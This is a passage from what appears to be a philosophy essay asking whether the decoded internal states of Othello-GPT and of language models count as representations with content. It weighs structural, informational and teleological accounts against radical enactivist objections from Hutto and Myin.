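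Artiga replies that these critics are right about the weakest reading of exploitation, which the cricket's cell satisfies, but not about stricter ones. Artiga thinks the stricter readings create a new problem, however, so this reply does not save the structural account. Suppose that a rat's place cells clearly represent and a cricket's cell does not. Both exploit a structural correspondence in some sense, but only the place cells support offline planning, so it would be natural to conclude that planning makes the difference, not the correspondence. A system can also easily have some of the extra features without the others, as the body clock shows, so a definition that requires them all may not pick out any natural kind. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) defends the structural account against its critics.

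If Artiga is right, asking which features of Othello-GPT's code help it represent the board is more useful than asking whether the model contains a genuine map. The encoded board clearly differs from the cricket's cell in one respect, which is that the cell only makes the cricket flee, while the effect of the code for D4 depends on the rest of the board. In the opening described earlier, changing D4 makes one move illegal and three others legal. With different discs elsewhere, the same change would affect other moves or none. Detectors and maps may well differ only in degree, but a state that other components combine with many others is very different from a simple trigger.

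Facchin argued in 2021 that structural representations do not meet Ramsey's job description challenge. According to Maley, Facchin later disavowed his claims because he had conflated different kinds of structural representation. In 2024 Facchin distinguished four kinds, including maps and simulations. In a simulation, the steps of a computation correspond to the steps of a target process, as when a shop's program subtracts each sale from the inventory. A network that turns moves into board states might count as a simulation. Maley objects that almost any computer program would then qualify, so calling the network a simulation would do little to meet Ramsey's challenge.

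Facchin's withdrawal of his argument doesn't show that structural representations do the job of a representation. Maley advises separating the question of what format a representation has from whether something is a representation at all. The temperature of the Nikola Tesla statue in his office rises and falls with that of the air, so the statue has the same kind of matching structure as a thermometer, but it does not represent the air's temperature. Even if Othello-GPT's codes were arranged exactly like a board, one would still need independent reasons to think that they represent it.

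### Representations or causal mediators

Krakauer and Ramsey have recently raised an objection that bears directly on the editing experiments. Sprevak and Fallon summarise it in *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. It targets neuroscientists and philosophers who treat certain kinds of experimental evidence as support for neural representations, including Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that these researchers overstate what positing representations adds to explanation and prediction, because positing a causal mediator, a state on the path from input to output, would bring the same benefits.

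The objection applies with little change to artificial networks. Interpretability researchers even use the same vocabulary. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys their field using causal mediation analysis. Someone who sides with Krakauer and Ramsey could accept every result of the Othello experiments and still conclude that researchers have found only causal mediators, one for each of the board's 64 squares.

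One can reply by asking how the mediator theorist would predict the result of a new edit. The effect of changing D4 depends on the other 63 squares, so a list of effects seen in the past would soon run out. The experimenters instead look up what the rules of Othello allow on the edited board, and this works even for boards that no game could produce. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, provide a framework for this kind of reply. They use the theory of causal abstraction to say when a system implements a computation over representations, and they argue that the issue is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The idea is to compare the network with a simple program that keeps a board and lists the legal moves. Roughly, the network implements the program if matching changes to both have matching results:

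moves predicted after an edit to board B′ ≈ legal moves on B′

The evidence supports this for most edits to Othello-GPT, though shortcuts make the match imperfect late in the game.

This reply shows that the board is a better guide to the network than a list of causes and effects. It does not quite defeat the objection, because a mediator theorist can use the program too. On that view, Othello-GPT contains 64 switches whose joint effects happen to follow the rules of Othello, and they represent no more than a turnstile's states do. But the switches alone do not explain why the network's predictions are legal in actual games. To explain that, we must add that the switches are usually set to match the discs that the moves would have left on a board. A mediator theorist who adds this accepts that the network exploits a correspondence and only declines to call the result representation.

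Krakauer and Ramsey propose raising the standard of evidence, for example by looking at how higher-level computational operations "consume" a state. Othello-GPT does reasonably well by this standard too. Its later layers combine the codes for several squares into patterns that make a move legal. The transformer that later learned to identify which colour had more discs suggests that the board information is useful for other purposes too. A stronger demonstration would edit the encoded board in such a network and see whether its output on the disc task changed along with its predicted moves. If editing one state had the right effects on two unrelated tasks, that state would be much harder to describe as a link in a single causal chain.

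No edit can settle the dispute by itself. Drayson (2025), as summarised by Artiga and Martínez, argues that whether a scientist counts as manipulating a representation depends on prior assumptions about what representations are. Nanda and colleagues certainly changed something that affects the network's choice of moves, but calling it a representation of D4 also requires accepting a view about the job of a representation.

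### How well premise (3) holds up

Premise (3) is true of Othello-GPT if a representation's job is to stand in for something in a way that explains success. The code for a square stands in for a disc that never appears in the input. Other components combine it with the codes for other squares, and the network predicts legal moves because the codes usually match the discs. This is more than the cricket's cell does and a reasonable answer to Ramsey's challenge. Someone who insists that only maps can do the job should withhold judgement, because the evidence fits 64 well-connected codes at least as well as a single map, and nothing indicates that the network uses the board to plan.

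The chess networks that Karvonen edited support the premise in a similar way, although his test was easier to pass. The dates encoded in language models are more like the reading on a gauge, because they are analogue and clearly affect the answer. Encoded places give the premise little support, since it is still unclear how much language models use them.

One can accept the premise for Othello-GPT without concluding that Watt's governor has representations. The angle of the governor's arms has the same effect on the valve whatever else is happening, and the engine's speed acts on the arms at every moment. An anti-representationalist who says that the governor merely responds to the engine can therefore admit that Othello-GPT does something different.

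## What the decoded states would be about: boards, transcripts or the world

Names like "D4 is mine" for the codes in Othello-GPT come from the labels that researchers used to train their probes. If the codes have content, those labels could misdescribe it, much as "black" and "white" turned out to be poor labels for the discs. The codes could be about discs on a board, the history of moves, or which moves are legal next.

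### Discs, past moves and legal moves

Correlation can't separate the board from the history, because the moves determine the position. Let s be a transcript, B(s) the board it leads to, and H the set of all transcripts that leave D4 with a disc of the player about to move. Then

D4 is "mine" on B(s) if and only if s is in H

Each possible state of the square D4 corresponds to a set of transcripts, those whose moves leave the square in that state. An activation that carries information about the state of D4 therefore carries exactly as much about which of these sets the transcript belongs to. A sceptic could say that the network's code for D4 only classifies transcripts.

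Edits that produce impossible positions challenge this view. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that Othello-GPT can find permissible moves even on boards that no legal game reaches. Such a board could be laid out with physical discs, but no transcript belongs to all 64 of the sets that the edited codes would pick out. The sceptic can reply that each code classifies transcripts separately and keeps its usual effects even when the codes contradict one another. This reply is coherent, but those effects are easiest to describe in terms of discs. For example, C3 is legal because a disc on D4 would be trapped.

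It is also hard to say what the transcripts in H have in common without mentioning a board. Facts about who played where, and when, are not enough, because the moves determine a position only under particular rules. Chawla and colleagues showed this with a network trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs flip. Many transcripts are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network's codes for the two games differed most for the squares whose contents were most likely to differ between the games. Adjusting a few internal components also changed which rules the network followed after the same transcript. Of the probability it gave to moves legal in only one of the games, the share for ordinary Othello was 48 per cent without the adjustment, 68 per cent with an adjustment towards ordinary Othello, and 1 per cent with an adjustment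 towards the variant. The sceptic can build the rules into the definition of H, but then H is just the set of transcripts that produce a certain board.

The legal moves are a more serious rival, since they are all the network has to predict, and different boards can share them. In the opening described earlier, for example, White's three legal replies to D3 would stay the same if the disc on D3 were removed. The legal moves would differ only a move later. If White plays C3, Black can answer at B3 only if there is a black disc on D3.

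Vafa and colleagues found some support for the legal-moves reading when they further trained move-predicting networks to output the whole board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often allowed the right moves, so the networks seemed to recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. They also point out that a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of several decodable states a network uses. But a linear probe can read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, which would not be possible if the network encoded only the legal moves. A more direct test would be to erase D3 inside the network, let White play C3, and see whether the network still predicts B3.

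There is also a principled reason to prefer the board. In games of random legal moves,

P(next move | history) = P(next move | board, player to move) = P(next move | legal moves)

The board and the player to move determine which moves are legal now and which will be legal after any further moves. The current legal moves don't determine the later ones, though a code would be about them if it were about whatever is most directly relevant to the next move. The board and the player to move are slightly more than the least information needed to predict the rest of the game, because towards the end some discs can no longer affect any move.

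The board is therefore the best candidate for what the codes are about in the middle layers, where edits to single discs work well. Activations in later layers may be about legal moves instead.

### The same transcripts, another game

All of this assumes that the game is Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* lists, among the "bridge principles" needed to interpret Othello-GPT, the convention that maps each move token to a square. The network has no access to that convention. Suppose two rival lords compete for 64 villages, each loyal to one lord or to neither. The lords claim villages by Othello's rules, with fixed lists of villages in place of lines of squares. The same transcripts would then record this contest. A network trained on them would have the same weights, and every probe and edit would give the same result. No experiment inside the network could show that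 its codes are about discs rather than villages.

Even someone who knows that the game is Othello can't tell from the transcripts alone which token stands for which square. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8, which moves D3 to C4, leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The starting position has four such symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing, so there are four equally good ways to match the tokens to the squares.

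Chawla and colleagues ran an experiment close to this thought experiment. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. At first sight the probe directions for the two versions were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. A single rotation Ω also worked for the activations themselves:

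Ω · (activations for an ordinary game) ≈ activations for the same game with scrambled names

When the researchers fed the network an ordinary game and applied this rotation at any layer but the last, it predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. So what the network learned is largely independent of the names. This is good evidence that it learned the structure of the game, but many things can share the same structure. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone does not settle what a state refers to, and that a theory of content has to add something.

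The obvious addition is the causal history of the training data. The synthetic transcripts came from a program that had to keep track of Othello positions, which rules out the villages and settles which token goes with which square. But this explanation appeals to facts outside the network. Strictly speaking, the "board" in that history was a record in a computer's memory, and no physical board was needed.

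### The octopus

For language models, the corresponding choice is between the world and text about the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for text in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, yet it seems to have no way of connecting the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what language means.

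Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when asked for something new, such as help building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. That leaves the intuition that the octopus's messages have meaning only for the people who read them. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view about what the octopus can represent, but they suggest that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see.

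### Williams's argument

Williams calls the problem text-boundedness. A language model takes in and produces text, and is trained almost entirely on text, so it is hard to see how its states could be about anything else. He agrees that activations correspond to relations among colours and places, but they may do so only because they match the statistics of text, which in turn match the world. A correspondence with the world can ground content only if the model exploits it. Williams divides this into two requirements.

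One requirement is that the model's processing must respond to relations among its states. Williams finds some evidence for this in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a language model named Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activations. When the researchers added the same vector as the model was about to answer "China", it tended to answer "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

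The other requirement is that the model's success must depend on how well its states match the world. Whether a model meets it depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but it would correctly predict what people usually write. Williams proposes that a model's training determines which standard applies. Training on text alone rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning on human feedback can reward answers for being true.

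A model trained only on text could still have states about the world. It might use an accurate map of capitals as a step towards predicting words. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the right capital and then choose a plausible mistake. Or it might predict words directly from which names occur together. Williams suggests altering the model's internal geometry to fit either the world or word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The two should differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names may well appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they edited encoded locations, but they didn't try edits that fit word statistics. They also scored the model on geographical truth, which Williams thinks is the wrong standard for a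 model trained only to predict text. He concludes that real-world content is a serious possibility that nobody has yet established.

His test would rule out reliance on crude word associations, but it might not rule out a more careful textual reading. The states could track which name usually follows "the capital of Australia is". That statistic matches the real capitals wherever most writers get them right, so only widespread mistakes could separate the two readings. Separating them was easier in Othello, because experimenters could create boards that matched no transcript.

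### Two routes from text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident that language models have states about the world. On their account, a state must carry information about the thing it represents, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet. Most people have never come near enriched uranium but can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it, and similar chains connect language models to the world.

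The condition about function is harder. Patrick Butlin (2021) had already asked whether a language model's history connects it to the right things. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) reports that Butlin thought chatbots could share human concepts, because they learn from the people they talk to and can defer to experts, but that he didn't extend this view to models trained only on text.

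Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can come to be about the world, mainly through fine-tuning on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the facts. The model can still make mistakes, since a state with the function of tracking something can fail to do so.

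This route doesn't cover most of the evidence about language models discussed earlier. Neither Othello-GPT nor the models in which Gurnee and Tegmark found their maps were fine-tuned on preferences. Even for a chatbot, one would have to show that fine-tuning acted on the states that encode places or dates.

The other route is training on prediction alone. There are far more ways to describe states of the world than there are states, so tracking the state can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's leading example is Othello-GPT. They argue that its codes persisted because they helped it predict legal moves, and so acquired the function of carrying information about the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, such as games with strict rules. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they say they hold this argument "more tentatively" than the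 one about fine-tuning.

However, selection does not obviously favour the board over the transcript. Throughout training, whenever a code carried the right information about D4, it also carried the right information about the transcript, and both helped equally. Coelho Mollo and Millière set such worries aside because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations and think it is misguided to demand perfectly determinate content. This is reasonable if the best explanation determines what a state is about, and for Othello-GPT the best explanation mentions the board. But then the history of selection could not determine what the state is about on its own.

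Søgaard thinks that language models can refer to things in the world but rejects the idea that fine-tuning is what enables them to. Suppose a model already performs so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The original and fine-tuned models are then identical, yet on the view Søgaard rejects, only the fine-tuned one and its copies would have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar difference between a trained model and an untrained one that happens to have the same weights. History could reasonably matter, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But content that depends on history in this way can't explain any difference in what the two models do.

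Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the human raters, rather than the model, supply the connection to the world. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a chatbot's answers only have to satisfy people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that any reference in these models is derivative, so they avoid the problem of grounding without solving it.

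A connection can be real even if it passes through other people, as the uranium example shows. But Cojocariu's point reveals another ambiguity, because training rewards a false answer when raters share the false belief. It may therefore select states for tracking what raters accept rather than what is true. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer models that learn to control robots. Some of these models' states persist because they help bring about changes in the world, so a rater's opinion matters less.

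### How much stays open, in networks and in brains

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of several theories of representation. Their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support fairly ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process like selection. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence strong overall but also discuss negative results, such as the incoherent street maps recovered from the taxi networks.

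Even if the decoded states meet every condition, the theories may still differ on what the states represent. On a theory based on information, a state could be about the board or the transcript, and on one based on structure, it could be about the board or the villages. Meeting many conditions is therefore better evidence that a state represents something than evidence of what it represents.

Some of the same difficulty arises with brains. Toads and frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report the philosopher Karen Neander's account, on which the toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects. On Shea's approach, which Williams follows, the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects, because catching them made snapping worthwhile. These philosophers don't disagree about the neurons or the behaviour. So if having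 to choose between descriptions that nearly always apply together were enough to rule out content, brain states would have no content either.

An animal's interactions with the world help determine what its brain represents, even when other things share the same structure. Williams imagines that the distances among points in a frog's neural activity happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids, because it catches and eats flies and never interacts with asteroids. Othello-GPT doesn't interact with boards or villages. Only the origin of its training data connects it to one of them, so its content is less determinate than a frog's unless such indirect connections count.

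If they do count, little uncertainty remains about Othello-GPT. The board is a better candidate than the legal moves, and choosing between the board and the transcript doesn't change when an unedited code is correct, because the two always agree. The uncertainty is larger for language models, whose states could be about places or about what people write about places. In a case like the move to Kraków, the model's answer is correct on one of these readings and mistaken on the other.

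## The enactivist reply that decoded structure has no content

Anyone who asks whether Othello-GPT's codes are about a board or a transcript assumes that the codes have content. Radical enactivists reject that assumption. Hutto and Myin do not seem to have responded in print to the Othello experiments, so a reply on their behalf has to draw on arguments that they and their collaborators have published, mostly about brains.

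### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's book *Radicalizing Enactivism* opposes the view that even the most basic cognition must involve content. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

(a) A state has content only if it has correctness conditions, meaning that things must be a certain way for the state to be right.

(b) Neither covariation with a thing nor similarity to it gives a state correctness conditions.

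(c) Nobody has shown, in terms that natural science could accept, what else does.

(d) Explanations of basic cognition should therefore do without content and rely on contentless structure.

Most of their opponents accept (a). A review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* describes the hard problem more broadly, as having to account for truth, reference, accuracy and logical properties, and this broader version matters later.

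Numbers help to show why (b) is plausible for covariation. Suppose a certain activation pattern occurs in 1,000 positions, and the disc on D4 is "mine" in 996 of them. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information very strictly. As Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, explains, a state v carries the information that i only if

P(i | v) = 1

Given the pattern, the probability that D4 is "mine" is 0.996, short of the 1 that Dretske requires, so the pattern doesn't carry that information. It carries only the information that either D4 is "mine" or the position is like one of the four exceptions. That is true in all 1,000 positions, so none of them counts as a mistake. A looser measure such as mutual information would show a strong correlation, but it wouldn't make the four exceptions errors either. Dretske accepted that information in his sense can't misinform, and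 concluded that carrying it isn't enough for representation.

The step from (c) to (d) is weaker. The lack of an accepted theory of content doesn't show that there is no content, just as breeders relied on heredity long before anyone could explain it. *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* describes the book's strategy as an attempt to show that theories of content are utterly hopeless, which works only if every theory fails. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski replies that the hard problem was solved decades ago. Even if he is wrong, (c) supports at most a burden-of-proof rule that nobody should posit content where contentless structure explains just as much.

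Miłkowski also points out that nobody can consistently deny all content, because the denial would then be neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin avoid this by allowing content to people who share a language. But they must then give their own explanation of how shared practices make some statements correct and others incorrect. If part of the explanation is that people correct one another, the corrections a network receives in training might do something similar.

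### Resemblance without content

Othello-GPT's codes covary with individual discs and together match the whole board, and the network's success depends on this match. In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that brains may contain structures like this, and that citing the similarity can be a promising way to explain how an agent copes with its environment. But they deny that similarity gives a structure content.

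They are attacking an inference that defenders of structural representation make. An inner structure can match its target more or less closely, so it can be more or less accurate, and whatever can be accurate or inaccurate has content. The move from "close" to "accurate" is the doubtful one. Let B be the board that the moves have produced and B̂ the board that a probe decodes from the network, and define

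d(B̂, B) = the number of squares on which B̂ and B differ

If the decoded board B̂ has one disc wrong, the distance d between B̂ and B is 1. But we can calculate d for any two boards, including B̂ and a board from an unrelated game, and a large distance between those two is not a mistake. The distance counts errors only if B̂ ought to match B, and the calculation does not establish that it ought to.

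Segundo-Ortin and Hutto compare such structures to the tides. Someone who knows how tides work can infer the moon's position from the water level because the two really correspond. But only the person's claim is true or false, and the sea isn't inaccurate when wind pushes it higher than usual. Similarly, a researcher using a probe can be wrong to say "the network has D4 as White's", but it doesn't follow that the activations can be wrong.

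Some philosophers think that whether an inner structure has content depends on how the system itself responds to mismatches. Jonny Lee argued in 2018 that if a system adjusts its behaviour when an inner structure fails to match its task, the best explanation mentions error and therefore content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with the example of a machine that has several keys, one of which opens a lock. When a key won't turn, the resistance makes the machine try the next one, until the lock opens. The machine is sensitive to a mismatch and corrects it, but no part of it represents the mismatch. There is little evidence that Othello-GPT detects errors in its board. If researchers found a mechanism that did this, an enactivist could still use the lock example to deny that it involved content.

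### What an enactivist can grant about Othello-GPT

An enactivist can accept premise (1), that researchers can decode the board, with a reservation about vocabulary. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin ask what would justify talk of "encoding" once semantic properties are set aside, and they warn against treating contentless information as a commodity that a brain picks up, stores and modifies. Applied to Othello-GPT, their warning is that activations don't contain a board the way a box contains discs. But one can state the result without implying that they do, by saying that a weighted sum of activation values predicts the state of each square.

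An enactivist can also accept premise (2), that the network uses the decoded state. They can say that the activations affect the predicted moves and that the predictions are legal because the activations usually match the board.

How much of premise (3) an enactivist can grant depends on what it takes for a state to count as a representation. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto take Ramsey's challenge to require that a state have content and play its causal role because of that content, so a state without content fails. If the state only has to stand in for something in a way that explains success, an enactivist can grant much more, but would still ask whether anything uses the stand-in as a map.

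Several philosophers take the firing of a rat's place cells before a run as evidence that the rat plans its route with an inner map. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that planning would require other parts of the brain to evaluate the routes and choose among them, and that it remained unclear whether or where this happens. Their doubt has less force for Othello-GPT, because researchers can examine every connection and have found units that combine the codes for several squares. Still, nothing in the network resembles comparing routes on a map before choosing one.

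In the opening described earlier, D4 holds a black disc and White is about to move. Suppose the network's code for D4 nevertheless reads "mine", and the network rates D2 highly although D2 is illegal. Representationalists and enactivists agree that the network predicted an illegal move because an inner state failed to match D4. They disagree only over whether the mismatch made that state incorrect, and so whether the network misrepresented D4.

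### Whether training supplies a standard of error

Training is the obvious place to look for a standard of correctness. Dretske looked for one in learning, and Rupert defends a version of Dretske's theory against Hutto and Myin.

In Rupert's illustration, a person has an inner state that responds to cows but sometimes also to horses, so it carries only the information "cow or horse". Suppose the state comes to trigger fetching a milking stool, because doing so brought a reward when a cow was there but not when a horse was. Only the cows explain why the state came to control this behaviour. On Dretske's view, it thereby acquired the function of indicating cows, and a response to a horse is now an error.

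The same reasoning applies to Othello-GPT, much as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of function. Treating a pattern of activations as a sign that D4 was "mine" improved the predictions when it was and tended to make them worse when it wasn't, and training adjusted the connections accordingly. The positions in which D4 was "mine" therefore explain why the network's later layers treat the pattern as they do. If that gives the pattern its function, then

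the code for D4 is correct after transcript s if and only if it matches D4 on B(s)

where B(s) is the board that s produces. The four exceptions in the earlier example would then be errors, which covariation alone could not make them.

Dretske required learning by reinforcement, in which success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Rupert also allows other kinds of learning, including backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights. He also requires that the state belong to a system whose organisation explains intelligent behaviour, and that it help direct behaviour towards the thing it represents. Othello-GPT clearly meets the learning condition. Whether it meets the other two is arguable. Rupert counts playing games as intelligent behaviour, but the network only predicts legal moves and never acts on a board.

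*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly holds that a machine's states can acquire content once the machine interacts with its environment, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Othello-GPT gets feedback on its predictions but doesn't interact with anything, so it meets only part of this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein are less demanding and argue that language models' training satisfies the requirement of selection.

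Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that a history of selection can explain why frogs snap at certain things and not others, but can't determine whether the frog's visual system represents those things as black dots, as flies or as food. They conclude that selection explains how organisms come to target parts of the world, but not how they pick things out under a description, which content requires. An enactivist could make the same argument about Othello-GPT, since its training history doesn't favour the board over the transcript as what its internal states represent.

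This kind of indeterminacy earlier seemed a poor reason to deny content to the network, because the same reasoning would rule out content in brains. That defence fails against radical enactivists such as Hutto and Myin, who already think that most of what brains do involves no content.

A better response returns to premise (a), which requires only correctness conditions. An unedited code for D4 is always either correct under both descriptions or incorrect under both. The frog is a harder case because its two descriptions have different correctness conditions when a black dot is not a fly. An enactivist who insists on one privileged description for Othello-GPT is asking for more than correctness conditions, and should explain why basic content needs it. Sentences can differ in meaning even if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, but that may be specific to language.

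The enactivist can also make the serious objection that failing to perform a function isn't the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Yet the heart's function is to do one thing in all circumstances, whereas the code for D4 should be in one of several states depending on the game, and the rules determine which one. That looks much more like a standard of accuracy. But this standard also gives content to very simple devices. A thermostat contains a metal strip that its makers designed to bend with the temperature, and a badly adjusted strip would count as inaccurate too. Hutto and Myin would find this absurd, while Rupert could say that the strip may represent something in a minimal sense but is not a *mental* representation, because it plays no part in a cognitive system.

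### Whether predicting interventions requires content

Rupert's other argument is that philosophers should treat content as scientists treat any theoretical posit, by defining it and then seeing whether models that use it explain the data. On this approach, failing to see by reflection alone how a causal relation could amount to content is not an objection.

He also rejects the complaint that covariation is too common in nature to be the basis of representation. Electrostatic forces are everywhere too, and they help copy genetic information, but nobody concludes that molecular biology has no legitimate concepts of its own. Likewise, whether covariation can be the basis of representation depends on its role in a particular kind of system. This is a good answer to one argument for (b), but it doesn't show that the role has to involve correctness.

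Assigning contents and testing them can also help deal with some rival interpretations. Rupert imagines someone with an inner state that helps produce behaviour towards an acquaintance, John. One day the state leads this person to greet a stranger, Tom, with "Hi, John". A modeller who said that the state represents "John or Tom" would fit the data perfectly, but only by overfitting, which means tailoring a model to the accidents of one sample, and the model would probably do worse on new data. Similarly, one could say that a code in Othello-GPT means "D4 is mine, or this is one of the late positions in which the code misfires", but the simpler label "D4 is mine" is more useful for predicting what happens after a new edit or in a newly trained network.

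If successful prediction justifies positing content, the Othello edits appear to provide strong justification, because the contents that researchers assigned to the codes led to accurate predictions even for impossible boards.

An enactivist can reply that the predictions never depended on whether the code was correct. The experimenters looked up the legal moves on the decoded board B̂ and ignored B, the board that the moves had actually produced. An edit to D4 makes B̂ differ from B, so on the representational account the edited code is false. But the prediction would be the same if D4 really were White's. Predicting whether the network's moves will be legal in the actual game does require B as well. But it is enough to know how closely B̂ matches B in the squares that matter, and the enactivist accepts that kind of similarity.

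The objection is a version of an old problem about how content could cause anything. Rupert borrows an example from Dretske in which a singer's high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken no matter what they meant. Similarly, Othello-GPT's later layers respond to numbers, and the same numbers would have the same effects in a network whose states meant nothing.

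Dretske's solution was to distinguish what triggers an event from what arranged things so that one event triggers another. A state's meaning doesn't trigger behaviour, but the learning that gave the state its meaning also explains why it is connected to that behaviour. In Othello-GPT, the activations in the middle layers trigger the prediction, while the states of the discs in the training games explain why the weights turn those activations into those moves. On this account, content helps explain how the network came to be as it is, but it doesn't help predict the result of an edit. Hutto and Myin could again describe this history in terms of correspondence, saying that training adjusted the weights until the activations matched the structure of the training games.

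*Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, takes the doubt about causation further. It responds to the argument that behavioural tests alone can't show that a language model is intelligent, because intelligence requires meaningful representations that the system uses to produce behaviour. The abstract rejects this requirement, arguing that contents may have no causal power even when inner states resemble their targets, and that researchers who probe language models assign contents for practical reasons. It suggests judging intelligence by success in behaviour, the complexity of the mechanism and the conditions of learning.

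If this is right, the impressive behaviour of later language models is no evidence for premise (4), because a system could be intelligent without contentful states. But the argument gives radical enactivists only limited support. It implies that content has no causal role in people either, and that representation is still a useful explanatory concept, whereas Hutto and Myin want to explain basic cognition without that concept. Egan takes a similar view to the argument's in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, where she holds that attributing content always serves a practical purpose.

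The edits are therefore much stronger evidence for the structural part of the representational account than for content. The claim that a state can be false needs support from the theory of function.

### Whether the dispute is verbal

The two sides may disagree only about a word. Both accept that training tuned the code for D4 to match the disc and that the code can fail to match it, but only one side calls the code false when it fails. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical blog post, raises this objection against Hutto and Myin. It argues that they refuse to count anything as genuine representation if it falls short of the truth, reference and inference found in language, even if a theory of biological function can account for it, and concludes that the dispute is then "merely verbal".

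The post also says that explanations without representations have so far failed to extend to sophisticated abilities. This is a fair objection to theories that rely only on immediate interaction with the environment. It does not apply to an enactivist who accepts inner structures that match their targets, because that enactivist can use almost everything in the accepted explanation of Othello-GPT. However, this position is much less radical than it first appears, because an enactivist who grants that Othello-GPT depends on a board-like structure has given up, at least for this network, the kind of opposition to inner models that Brooks's robots supported.

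Hutto and Myin deny that the dispute over representation is merely verbal. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 2017 that whether cognitive science needs a representational theory of mind is a bad question, with no practical or theoretical importance. *Much ado about nothing?* replies that the question affects how we conceive of minds and which framework the sciences of the mind should adopt. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) add that whether representationalism is right matters to how far cognition extends. They also argue that pure functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, gives no substantive criterion for what counts as cognition. So an enactivist can accept a functional description of Othello-GPT without accepting that the network thinks.

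These replies show that the general dispute has consequences for research, but not that it has any for the D4 code, where both sides would predict the same results from the same edits. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* acknowledges that arguments for radical enactivism have assumed an opponent who believes in content in a substantial sense. They have less force against a researcher who uses "representation" only as a convenient label for the structure.

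But the two sides may disagree about more than words when it comes to the logical properties that the hard problem includes. A person who understands "there is a white disc on D4" can deny it, suppose it for the sake of argument or wonder whether it is true. Othello-GPT's codes have only a little of this flexibility. The codes for "mine" and "yours" exclude each other, and a unit that responds to three squares in a line does something like joining three statements with "and". This might be enough for Rupert, who requires only that processing be roughly inferential. No experiment has shown that the network can treat a disc as merely possible.

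Researchers could test for such an ability by training a network on transcripts with some moves hidden, so that two boards remain possible, and checking whether the network keeps both boards distinct until a later move rules one out. If it did, its states would be more like a person's thoughts about the board. Hutto and Myin could still describe the two competing structures without content, but their refusal to speak of content would begin to look more like a choice of words.

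### The objection that networks are not alive

Other enactivists reject claims about knowledge or understanding in trained networks because they think instead that meaning depends on being a living agent with something at stake. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both are called "enactivism", but their defenders disagree. Alva Noë, who developed an earlier enactive approach centred on how the world is present to us, has explained why Hutto and Myin's more radical proposal doesn't persuade him.

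In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that language models may have some knowledge of the world. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view, language models are also tools, and perform our tasks rather than any of their own.

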